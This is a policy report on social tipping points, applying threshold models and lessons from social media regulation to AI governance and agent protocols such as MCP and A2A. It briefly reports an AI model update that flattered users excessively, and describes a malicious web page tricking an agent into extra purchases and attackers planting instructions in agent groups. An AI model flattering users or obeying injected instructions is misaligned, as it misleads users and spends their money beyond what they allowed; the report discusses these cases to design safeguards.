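Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point among real people. They recruited 194 participants online and split them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name, and the researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

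In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the group, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other participants had adopted the new name. In the other five groups, where the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

In Centola and colleagues' model, a quarter of a group can change which name the rest use. People remember roughly their last 12 rounds and use whichever name they met more often. If 25% of the group always uses the new name, about 3% of the others will at first have met it often enough by chance to switch. They then expose more people to it, and the share keeps rising until nearly everyone has switched. With a minority of 21%, too few people switch to sustain the spread, and it stops when about 2% of the others use the new name. This rough calculation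 puts the tipping point at about 24%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues found for large groups.

The researchers warn that 25% is not a universal figure. People with longer memories are harder to move, and nobody in the experiment had a reason to care which name won. A minister who saves money by dismissing caseworkers does have a reason to care about the outcome, so a committed quarter of ministers might not persuade the rest.

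*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a similar game played by language models instead of people. Most groups consisted of 24 copies of one model. Each copy saw only its own last few rounds, and its instructions did not mention a group. For each of the four models tested, the copies still settled on shared names.

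The share of committed agents needed to overturn a name ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another. It also depended on the name, because groups tended to favour one of the two names on offer and gave up the other much more easily. With one model, groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

This preference didn't show up when the researchers tested copies one at a time. A new copy choosing between Q and M picked each about half the time. The bias appeared by the third round. For example, after one sequence of two failed matches, copies of one model chose M 85% of the time. After the mirror-image sequence, they chose Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tests a single AI agent could miss a bias that appears only in groups. Ashery and colleagues recommend testing groups as well.

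The models date from 2023 and 2024, and picking a letter is much simpler than deciding a welfare claim, so these percentages probably don't apply to current agents at work. The finding that the threshold differs between models and between options seems more likely to hold. Ashery and colleagues also cite estimates for human societies that range from 0.3% to 40%, so a reformer can't just aim for a quarter of the population.

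### Kicks, shifts and how to score them

Climate researchers have tried to turn these ideas into a method. In *Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition* (2019), Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues proposed searching for such points, which are places or moments where a small, deliberate change has a large effect. They distinguished kicks, which change a system's current state but not its rules, from shifts, which change the rules.

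Subsidies for solar panels were a kick. As manufacturers made more panels, they learned to make them more cheaply, and the price has fallen more than 6,000-fold since 1956. Once solar power is the cheapest option, people buy it without a subsidy. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was a shift. It set a target for 2050 and created an independent committee to propose five-year carbon budgets and report on progress, though it did not immediately change how anyone produced energy. A later government can still miss a budget, but the failure would be public and could lead to a lawsuit.

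Mealy, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitive intervention points*, added that sensitive points also include well-connected people or firms and short periods such as policy windows. They score a proposal on three criteria:

- Trigger potential is high if people can start the intervention easily and others would find it hard to reverse.
- Impact potential depends on how large the effect is compared with the effort, how far it spreads and how soon it arrives.
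- Risk potential covers uncertainty, side effects and harm to other goals.

They applied this to 20 climate policies that experts had suggested. The three that scored highest were investing in clean technologies whose costs keep falling, central bank rules that reduce the value of polluting assets as collateral, and better disclosure of climate-related financial risks. The scores are partly subjective, since they are based on the literature, conversations with experts and, where possible, models.

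Mealy and colleagues also caution that a self-reinforcing process need not have a tipping point. Facebook grew because each user attracted others, but this kind of growth can happen without a threshold.

Ilona Otto and colleagues had made a similar search in *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050* (2020). They consulted experts and chose six interventions, including ending fossil fuel subsidies, building carbon-neutral cities, selling fossil fuel investments and teaching more about climate change. The list shows where experts expected tipping, which is weaker evidence than a measured threshold.

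*Leverage Points* (1999), by the American systems researcher Donella Meadows, seems to contradict some of these recommendations. It ranks twelve places to intervene in a system, with numbers such as taxes and subsidies at the bottom, information flows and rules higher, and the system's goals and people's basic assumptions near the top. To show the power of information, Meadows repeated a story about identical houses in which people used 30% less electricity if the meter was in the front hall instead of the basement.

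Solar subsidies rank low on this list, yet they had a large effect because they set off a self-reinforcing process, which ranks higher. Meadows allowed that numbers can matter a great deal in such cases. Mealy and colleagues object that many of her top-ranked places are very hard to change. Within a year, a welfare ministry could publish how accurate its staff are without AI, but persuading a government to value its citizens' influence for its own sake would take much longer, and no one knows how to do it.

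### Four candidates for AI policy

Mealy and colleagues scored only climate policies. The table below applies their criteria to AI, rating four policies by how well they would preserve people's ability to replace an AI system or work without it. The ratings are rough judgements made for this report, not published findings.

| Candidate | Type | Self-reinforcing process | Trigger | Impact | Risk |
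|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement rule: public bodies buy only AI they can leave | Mostly a kick | More buyers make exit tools cheaper for the next buyer | High | Medium | Low |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | Shift | More policies produce better data, which attract more insurers | Low | Low | Medium |
| Liability default: whoever deploys AI pays for harm unless a skilled person checked the decision | Shift | The more firms keep a human check, the more careless the others look | Medium | Medium | High |
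| Leading firm's norm: no sales to essential services without a tested fallback | Kick | Each firm that follows makes it less costly for the next | Medium | Low | Medium |

**Procurement rules** are the only candidate with a threshold that someone could calculate beforehand. Suppose a supplier would have to spend $10 million to build a tool that exports a ministry's records in a format rival suppliers can read, and each ministry would pay $500,000 for it. The supplier needs 20 buyers to cover its costs. If 12 ministries commit, it is $4 million short; if only two commit, it is $9 million short. A government that pays the missing $4 million gets a tool that later buyers can have at little extra cost. Officials can often adopt a procurement rule without a new law. Their successors could drop the rule, but the tool would still exist.

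**Compulsory insurance** could improve as it spreads, because insurers can't price a risk accurately until they have seen enough claims. Insurers might also start testing products, as American fire insurers did in the 1890s when they funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Manufacturers came to want the lab's approval. But insurers might refuse to cover AI until they have data, in which case only companies rich enough to insure themselves could meet the requirement. The impact score is low because nobody can file a claim for a slow loss of influence.

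**A liability default** works through custom. When American courts decide whether a firm was negligent, they consider what similar firms usually do, though this isn't decisive. If most lenders have a trained person check each AI decision, a lender that doesn't will find its choice harder to defend. But if most hospitals follow an AI system's advice, a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong may look negligent. People could then defer to AI to avoid liability, which is why a liability default has the highest risk rating in the table.

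**A leading firm's norm** is the quickest to start. Safety frameworks, in which companies say what precautions they will take as their models improve, spread from firm to firm. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. Governments organised the summit, so imitation was not the only cause. Firms can also abandon a norm, as Anthropic did when it later dropped its pledge to pause.

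Granovetter's model also suggests that praising the first company to adopt a norm may be a mistake. Suppose five companies will each adopt the norm once 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 others have done so, respectively. The first adopts it anyway, and nobody follows. A large customer who wants the norm to spread should put pressure on the second company, because if that company becomes willing to adopt after just one other, all five will adopt.

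Procurement ranks highest here, although someone who cared mainly about permanence might prefer liability, since a court precedent can outlast several ministers. Technical standards for AI agents are another candidate, because each program that adopts a standard makes it more useful to the others.

Keeping caseworkers is the safeguard that would do most to preserve people's influence, but it is a poor candidate for tipping. Each ministry has to pay its own caseworkers' salaries, which don't fall as more ministries keep theirs, whereas an export tool gets cheaper as more ministries want it. Training is a partial exception, because colleges will go on training caseworkers only if enough agencies hire them, so each agency that keeps its staff makes it a little easier for the others to find recruits. Otherwise, supporters would probably have to win funding for caseworkers in each budget separately.

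### Objections to the idea

In *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit warned that researchers were using the term "social tipping point" too loosely. Under a stricter definition that she and several colleagues proposed in 2018, a small change must set off a process that drives itself, the system must end up in a different state, and the change must be hard to reverse. By this standard, many supposed tipping points are just fast changes. The spread of safety frameworks among AI companies probably doesn't qualify, because nobody has shown that it drove itself and at least one company has reversed part of its framework.

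Tipping points are also hard to predict because people can rarely measure a threshold before the event, as with the barrier in Arthur's market. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, raised problems with using cascade models to explain the Arab Spring uprisings. Even Centola and colleagues' model fits their experiment partly because they set its memory length from the same participants' behaviour.

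Defenders can reasonably reply that Macy and Evtushenko's results suggest large groups are more predictable than Granovetter's example implies. Some thresholds can also be measured beforehand, such as the price at which solar power undercuts coal. The procurement example would be a fair test of this kind, because the prediction would be wrong if 20 ministries signed up and the supplier still didn't build the tool.

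Reformers who can't measure a tipping threshold should prefer policies that are useful even if nothing tips. If 12 ministries insist on being able to stop using their AI systems, they are better off even if no others follow. But a leading firm that adopts a costly norm may gain nothing and lose customers to less careful rivals if no others adopt it.

Tipping can also do harm. Centola and colleagues note that governments could plant committed minorities in online communities, and cite research on people whom the Chinese government encouraged to change the subject on social media. In a forum with 1,000 real members, someone would need 334 fake accounts to make up a quarter of the total. AI agents could run that many cheaply, though people might not adapt to strangers' political opinions as readily as they adapted to names for a face. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could also spread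 a harmful norm through a group of AI agents by feeding instructions to some of them.

The loss of human skills might spread in the same way. Suppose each of 100 public agencies will dismiss its caseworkers once a certain number of others have done so without a disaster, and this threshold is different for each agency, from 0 to 99. In Granovetter's model, all of them eventually do so, but if a law makes the agency with threshold 10 keep its staff, the process stops at ten agencies.

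With Macy and Evtushenko's errors, a gap this narrow would fail at once, because about three more agencies would be expected to dismiss their staff in the next round anyway. If the law covered the 20 agencies with thresholds from 10 to 29, it would take about ten rounds on average, or a decade if a round is a budget year, before the first agency beyond the gap dismissed its staff. The simulated rioters could change their minds and go home, but an agency can't easily rehire caseworkers who have left, so even the wider law would slow the process without stopping it. Legislators would also have to guess which agencies to cover, perhaps by asking which ones had already run a pilot.

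## What social media governance shows about missed early chances

Nobody can yet check such guesses about AI, but we already know much of what followed the early choices about social media. People now often describe five of those choices as missed chances, and governments have spent the past few years trying to revise them.

### Section 230 and liability for posts

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. In 1991 another court had cleared a rival service, CompuServe, which did not check what users posted. These rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. US Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) to remove that reason. Under Section 230, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of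 what its users post, and the service can delete material in good faith without becoming liable for the rest.

Congress understood the problem it was solving, but it could not have foreseen Facebook, which launched eight years later. The main alternative was to make a service liable once someone had told it about an unlawful post. A federal appeals court ruled this out in 1997, in a case about hoax advertisements on AOL. Someone had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed a stranger's phone number. The judges reasoned that a service facing liability after every complaint would delete lawful posts to be safe.

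That burden was real but probably bearable. Congress chose notice and removal for copyright in 1998, and the European Union adopted a similar principle for illegal content in 2000. American platforms later grew very large in Europe under that rule.

By the time many legislators wanted to change Section 230, platforms carried billions of posts, and thousands of smaller sites also relied on the law's protection and would defend it. This is an example of policy feedback. In 2018, Congress narrowed the law and created a new federal offence to fight sex trafficking. Craigslist responded by closing its personal ads, and three years later a government audit found that federal prosecutors had used the new offence only once.

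### The age line of 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Legislators worried about sites that used games and prizes to get children's details. They had good evidence, since a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) survey that year found 89% of children's sites collected personal data and fewer than a tenth gave parents any control.

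Early proposals also gave some protection to teenagers up to 16. Companies objected, and so did civil liberties groups, which feared teenagers would lose private access to information about subjects such as contraception. A lighter rule for ages 13 to 15 would have cost businesses little in 1998, because few yet depended on teenagers' data.

Most large sites found it simplest to ban children under 13, so an age limit set to protect privacy became the usual minimum age for social media. The law applies to general sites only if they actually know that a user is under 13, which gave companies a reason not to find out. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, more than half of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and most of those parents had helped to create it.

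Raising the minimum age now means checking hundreds of millions of existing accounts, perhaps with identity documents or face scans that adults would have to provide too. But nobody had a good way to check ages in 1998 either, so a higher minimum then might only have led more users to enter false birth dates.

### Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram in 2012 and $19 billion for WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC approved both purchases. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue, so it was hard to show that it would become a serious competitor. But Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had given reason for suspicion when he wrote in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete".

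The FTC could have sued to stop the purchases, and might well have lost. It could also have approved them on the condition that Facebook keep the businesses separable until a review several years later. That would have made the purchases less attractive to Facebook, and perhaps lowered the price founders of similar companies could expect.

In December 2020 the FTC changed its mind and sued to undo both deals. Judge James Boasberg ruled against it in November 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that the FTC can seek an injunction only against a company that is breaking the law or about to. The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025, not in 2012. It argued that courts should also be able to remedy lingering harm from an old violation. Boasberg answered that this might be sensible, but Congress had not written the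 law that way.

By 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at content from friends. They mostly watched short videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok, which had reached the United States only in 2018. Meta had around 30% of the time people spent in a market that included TikTok and YouTube, and 54% if YouTube was left out, which was still well below the share at which courts usually find a monopoly.

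Boasberg did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly earlier, so his ruling doesn't show that the FTC was right to approve the purchases. Competition may have solved the problem, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, or Meta may have held a monopoly for years until TikTok weakened it. Either way, the FTC lost its best chance of proving the case by waiting. The law firm Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) suggests that the agency should move quickly in such markets or leave old mergers alone. In January, an appeals court will hear the FTC's challenge to the ruling, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

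### Portability and open interfaces

Data portability lets people who leave a social network take a copy of their data, such as photographs, to another service. They usually still can't use the new service to contact friends who stayed behind. Interoperability lets people on different services reach each other, as they can with email.

Regulators had tried both ideas before Facebook was large. In 2001 the Federal Communications Commission allowed AOL to merge with Time Warner on condition that AOL open its instant messenger to rivals before adding advanced video features. The commission dropped the condition two years later, when AOL's lead had shrunk. From 2003, Americans could keep their mobile numbers when they changed networks.

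Facebook opened much of its data to outside developers in 2007 because their apps made the site more useful. It later restricted apps that copied its main features, and in 2013 it stopped Vine, a video app owned by Twitter, from helping users find their Facebook friends. A rule against such cut-offs would have been easy to follow then, because the interfaces already existed.

But Facebook's critics later complained about openness as well, because it exposed people's data. A quiz app used the same kind of interface to collect data on up to 87 million people, mostly friends of those who had installed it, and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A good rule would have let users take their own contacts with them without handing over everything their friends had posted.

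Since then, companies have built security around closed systems. WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption in 2016, so a rival now has to match that encryption before the two services can exchange messages safely. American competition law has not made companies open these systems to rivals. In the FTC's case against Meta, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the FTC on interoperability without a trial in its 2024 *Order*.

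The European Union's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties began in March 2024, requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging apps that ask. Meta began offering these connections in Europe in late 2025, with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Few people have friends on either, so the rule has so far done little to help anyone leave WhatsApp.

### Ranking by engagement

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely a user is to click, comment or keep watching. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, YouTube began favouring watch time in 2012, and Instagram gave up its chronological feed in 2016. At first, ranking mostly helped people deal with having more posts than they could read.

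Facebook's staff were the first to see evidence of harm. In 2017 the company began to weight an "angry" emoji five times as heavily as a "like". Employees warned that this would favour divisive posts, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020. According to internal documents that the *Washington Post* described in 2021, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and were as active as before. Facebook could have made at least this correction three years earlier with almost no loss of activity.

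Ending ranking altogether would have much greater drawbacks. In an experiment around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the apps, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the older kind of feed was worse in at least one respect.

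Ranking has since become the main product. An algorithmic feed accounts for more than 70% of the time people spend on TikTok, and videos recommended by Meta's AI account for most of the time they spend on Instagram. Meta earned $161 billion from advertising in 2024. It later sued over California's restrictions on personalised feeds for children (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025).

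### What the late laws have achieved

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, submit to outside audits and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The EU issued the first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million over its misleading blue ticks, its archive of advertisements and its limits on researchers' access to data. In April 2025, it had fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for making users choose between tracking and paying a subscription. Boasberg wrote in his ruling that fewer than 0.01% of users took the ad-free version, so the choice on its own changed little.

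The British government proposed its online safety law in 2019, Parliament passed it in 2023, and age checks for pornography and other content harmful to children began in July 2025. Within days, apps that hide a user's location were among the most downloaded in the country.

Australia went further. Since December 2025 its largest platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the first official figures, which compare December with March:

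| Share of under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The number of accounts had therefore fallen by about a fifth, but the number of users had fallen by only about a twentieth. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating five platforms. The government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. The regulator's head pointed to "20 years of social media entrenchment" (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*).

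A separate study led by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. The ban may therefore have prevented an increase among under-16s, an effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

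Three months is too short to judge a law like this. It may be effective mainly for children who have not joined social media yet, and the first of them are only now reaching the age when their older siblings opened accounts. None of the figures show whether anyone's mental health has improved.

### The American trials

Congress has done less. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Families, school districts and states sued instead, and they worked around Section 230 by challenging the design of the apps rather than what users had posted.

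A 20-year-old Californian called Kaley brought the first case to reach a jury out of more than 1,500 similar ones. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent, knew their designs were dangerous and had failed to warn users, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026). *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the total award at $6 million and Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, or about $6 million every 16 minutes.

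The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta has avoided further verdicts of this kind. A teenager in Florida dropped his case days before trial (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). In October Meta settled with two more teenagers, which left Snap as the only defendant (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026).

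The states have won much more. In March, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for $375 million because it had failed to protect children from predators. Stocktonia reports that a New Mexico judge also ordered $942 million in penalties and a limit of 90 hours a month for minors. In August, two weeks into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay other states up to $17 billion over ten years. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta must give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also let these users choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised.

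Some of these terms depend on competitors. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the two-hour limit falls to one hour. EPIC, a privacy group, estimates that about 30% of the money also depends on TikTok and YouTube joining. That would leave about $12 billion guaranteed, or $1.2 billion a year, roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that it was "hardly a body blow", but she thought some of the changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation.

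So late action was possible, and the settlement may change more than the early laws did. But it came after Instagram's first teenage users had become adults. Someone who was 13 when the app launched in 2010 is now about 29.

### Were the chances really missed?

A chance is missed only if acting early would have been better, and there are three reasons to doubt that it would.

Early restraint let useful services grow. Section 230 also protects Wikipedia, review sites and small forums that could not afford lawyers. Users seem to value social media itself a good deal. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) found that the typical participant wanted about $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left were slightly happier, though, so the price may partly reflect habit.

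It may also reflect the fear of being left out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American college students about TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave it for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A service can therefore be popular and still make its users worse off, and nobody can tell this from the number of users.

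The evidence of harm is disputed as well. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in *Nature* that most studies had found small, mixed or no effects, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

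Haidt answers that studies of individuals can't detect a harm that falls on a group, since a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by comparing American colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. But that was between 2004 and 2006, before most students had smartphones, and the site was much simpler then. A jury's verdict about one woman doesn't settle the scientific question either. If researchers still disagree, legislators in 2012 can hardly be blamed for not knowing.

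Early rules might also have protected the largest companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers after the European Union's general privacy law took effect in 2018, and that Google's share grew relative to its rivals'. MySpace was the leading social network in 2005, and a rule that was expensive to follow might have kept Facebook small. This is a good objection to strict liability or costly age checks, but not to merger control or portability, because regulators' restraint in those areas helped the incumbent.

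The table gives a rough judgement of each choice. The last column covers whether people at the time knew of a workable alternative that was probably better, which is close to what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence.

| Choice | What people could have known | Harder to change now? | A missed chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | That some services would ignore complaints | Yes | Doubtful: the law also had large benefits |
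| Age line of 13 | That teenagers' data needed some protection and children could lie | Yes | Partly: a lighter rule to 16 was available |
| Two purchases | That Facebook might be buying future rivals | Yes, in court | Probably, for a later review; unclear for a ban |
| Closed interfaces | That users could not take their friends with them | Yes, because of encryption | Probably, if the rule had protected privacy |
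| Ranking | Little in 2006, much more by 2019 | Yes | Not at first, but clearly later |

The easier chances to act look more clearly missed than the dramatic ones. Congress and the FTC could have scheduled a 2008 review of the age cutoff or a 2017 review of the Instagram purchase without foreseeing teenage depression. Both reviews would have eased Collingridge's dilemma, because officials would have reconsidered those decisions once they knew more.

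TikTok's success complicates the idea that early choices locked in the social media market. TikTok overcame the advantage of Facebook's billions of users by building a feed that didn't depend on friends. But that feed relied more heavily on engagement-based ranking, and rivals copied it. Users could leave the leading company more easily than they could find a popular app without engagement-based ranking.

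### What carries over to AI

Companies can adjust an AI model to please its users, much as they can adjust a social media feed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, partly because the company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, whereas Facebook took three years to stop rewarding anger. But the flattery was easy to see in a single conversation, and a model that made people slightly more dependent each month would be harder to catch.

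Old mergers could also become a problem in AI. If Boasberg's reading survives the appeal, an AI company's purchase that the FTC approves today might be very hard to undo in court in ten years, when the company could point to competitors that don't exist yet. The starting point on liability is different from that of social media, because a chatbot writes its own answers. Cox and Wyden have said that Section 230 was not meant to protect such text, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

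AI has a much wider economic role than social media. If every teenager left Instagram, Meta would lose advertising revenue, but hospitals would stay open and people would still receive government benefits. The states that sued Meta did not need its software to write the lawsuit or its taxes to pay their lawyers. A state that depended on an AI company for its legal software and tax revenue might settle for less, or never sue. AI's possible benefits are also larger, for example in medicine, so a mistaken early restriction could do more harm than one on social media would have.

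The public turned against AI much sooner than it turned against social media. In 2015, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and the figure was still 50% in 2019. Most voters in the 2026 exit poll already expected AI to do more harm than good, four years after ChatGPT's release. Legislators therefore have political support they lacked when Facebook bought Instagram, while the industry is still changing quickly. But the campaign over social media eventually gained force from parents who could tell a jury what had happened to their child, and someone whose government has slowly stopped needing them has no comparable event to describe.

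Portability may be easier to achieve with AI. A person who leaves WhatsApp can no longer use it to message the people who stay, but an AI assistant is useful even if none of its user's friends have the same one. Someone who could take their conversation history and settings to another company would lose little by switching, if the two companies' systems could read the same formats.

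## Technical standards for AI agents

Companies are already agreeing on shared formats for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts and services. These formats let programs from different makers work together, but they also affect whether anyone can find out who an agent works for and stop the agent. Engineers may settle that before legislators consider it.

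Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant to buy a train ticket to Lyon for less than €100. The assistant has to find a railway's booking service (discovery) and prove which program it is and whom it acts for (authentication). The railway checks what Maria has allowed it to do (authorisation) and sells the ticket (action). Someone also needs to keep evidence of what happened (record). Two protocols now cover much of this process.

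### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. In MCP, the application Maria uses is the host. A part of it called the client sends messages to a server, which is the program the railway puts in front of its booking system. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026.

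For discovery, the client can request lists of the server's supported features and its tools, such as one for searching for trains and one for buying tickets. The client must already have the server's address.

Authentication and authorisation use OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The client asks to buy a ticket. The server refuses because the request has no access token, and its reply lists the permissions the client needs.
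2. The client looks up the authorisation server, which may belong to the railway or another company, and identifies itself there.
3. The client opens Maria's browser. She logs in and approves the purchase permission, and the authorisation server returns a code.
4. The client checks where the code came from, then exchanges it for a token that works only with the railway's server.
5. The client repeats the request with the token attached.

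Tying the token to one server prevents a dishonest hotel site from using a token Maria gave it to spend her money at the railway.

The client then specifies a tool, the destination and the date. The server can request more information, such as whether to buy a particular seat for €84, and the client resends its original request with the answer. The railway can't yet be sure that a person gave that answer. The maintainers are still discussing how a server could detect whether anyone is present.

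The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does the least to ensure a record of what agents do. Its July version standardises labels that let engineers follow a request through several systems, but each company decides which records to keep. The client supplies its own name with each request, which doesn't prove its identity. Authorisation is optional, so a server can accept requests from anyone.

### The Agent2Agent protocol

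The railway might have its own agent, which plans journeys without revealing how it works. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for this situation. MCP connects an agent to a tool, while A2A lets one agent delegate work to another, which may then use MCP itself.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the current version of A2A, which dates from March 2026. The railway publishes an agent card, a file at a standard address on its website that describes what its agent can do and how to reach it. Maria's assistant reads the card and sends a message, and the railway's agent usually opens a task with its own number. The task moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", and its product, here the ticket, is called an artifact.

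If the railway's agent needs Maria's approval, it changes the task's state to "authorisation required". Her assistant can answer, refuse or pass the request to her. This change doesn't itself permit anything, and an approval for one step doesn't automatically cover later ones.

A false card could send Maria's assistant to a thief, so the railway can sign its card to let others check whether anyone has altered it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes this as identity verification, but Ghumare points out that a valid signature doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy. A thief can sign a card too, so someone still has to confirm that the signature belongs to a real railway.

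### Who governs the protocols

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts both protocols. Anthropic donated MCP when the foundation launched in December 2025, and A2A moved there in August 2026. The foundation had 247 member organisations that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

Some members of the Agentic AI Foundation have more influence than others. Its board appointed a technical committee with one seat for each of the eight Platinum members. These are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg and Cloudflare (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The committee reviews new projects, while each protocol's maintainers decide what goes into that protocol. Anyone can propose a change to MCP, but proposals that match the maintainers' priorities get reviewed first.

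This is better for users than a protocol that one company controls, because rivals have to agree and no single company can withdraw it or redesign it for its own benefit. But all eight companies sell technology or use it in their business, and they could agree on a design that suits them and leaves out people like Maria. No consumer organisation, trade union or government has a seat on that committee.

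### An agent buys a ticket

The MCP steps above require Maria to be at her browser, but she may prefer to let her assistant buy the ticket at three in the morning if the price falls. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers recognise that more and more agents act for someone who isn't present, and that many systems handle this with pasted keys and long-lived tokens. Anyone who obtains one can often use it for months.

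In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed an alternative that extends OAuth with three tokens. One comes from a service that confirms Maria's identity, such as a government login. Another identifies the assistant and could come from the company that runs it. Maria then issues a delegation token that links the two and sets limits. It might let the assistant buy one ticket to Lyon for Friday, for at most €100, before midnight on Wednesday.

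The railway checks the tokens and the limits before it sells anything. If a malicious web page tricks the assistant into ordering ten tickets, the railway still sells only one, because the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The assistant could still buy one ticket from each of ten railways, so Maria's bank needs to enforce the limit as well. The tokens also can't ensure that the assistant picks a sensible train.

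The assistant might pass part of the job to a specialist agent that compares fares. That agent should get a narrower token that lets it search but not buy. If each agent can pass on only some of the authority it has, a long chain of agents can never do more than Maria allowed.

If Maria changes her mind, the company that issues the tokens can stop renewing them. If each token lasts an hour, the assistant could keep buying tickets for up to an hour after she cancels, or 30 minutes on average if she cancels at a random moment. The railway could instead check with the issuer before every sale, which would make her cancellation take effect at once, but the issuer would then learn about everything she buys.

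The tokens are also evidence if something goes wrong. If the assistant stays within its limits but books an inconvenient train, Maria will probably have to pay, though she may have a claim against the company that runs the assistant. If the railway ignores the €100 limit, the railway should bear the loss. If the company running the assistant let a thief take it over, that company is the obvious one to blame. Courts would still have to decide who pays, but it can't be the assistant, which has no money of its own and can't be sued.

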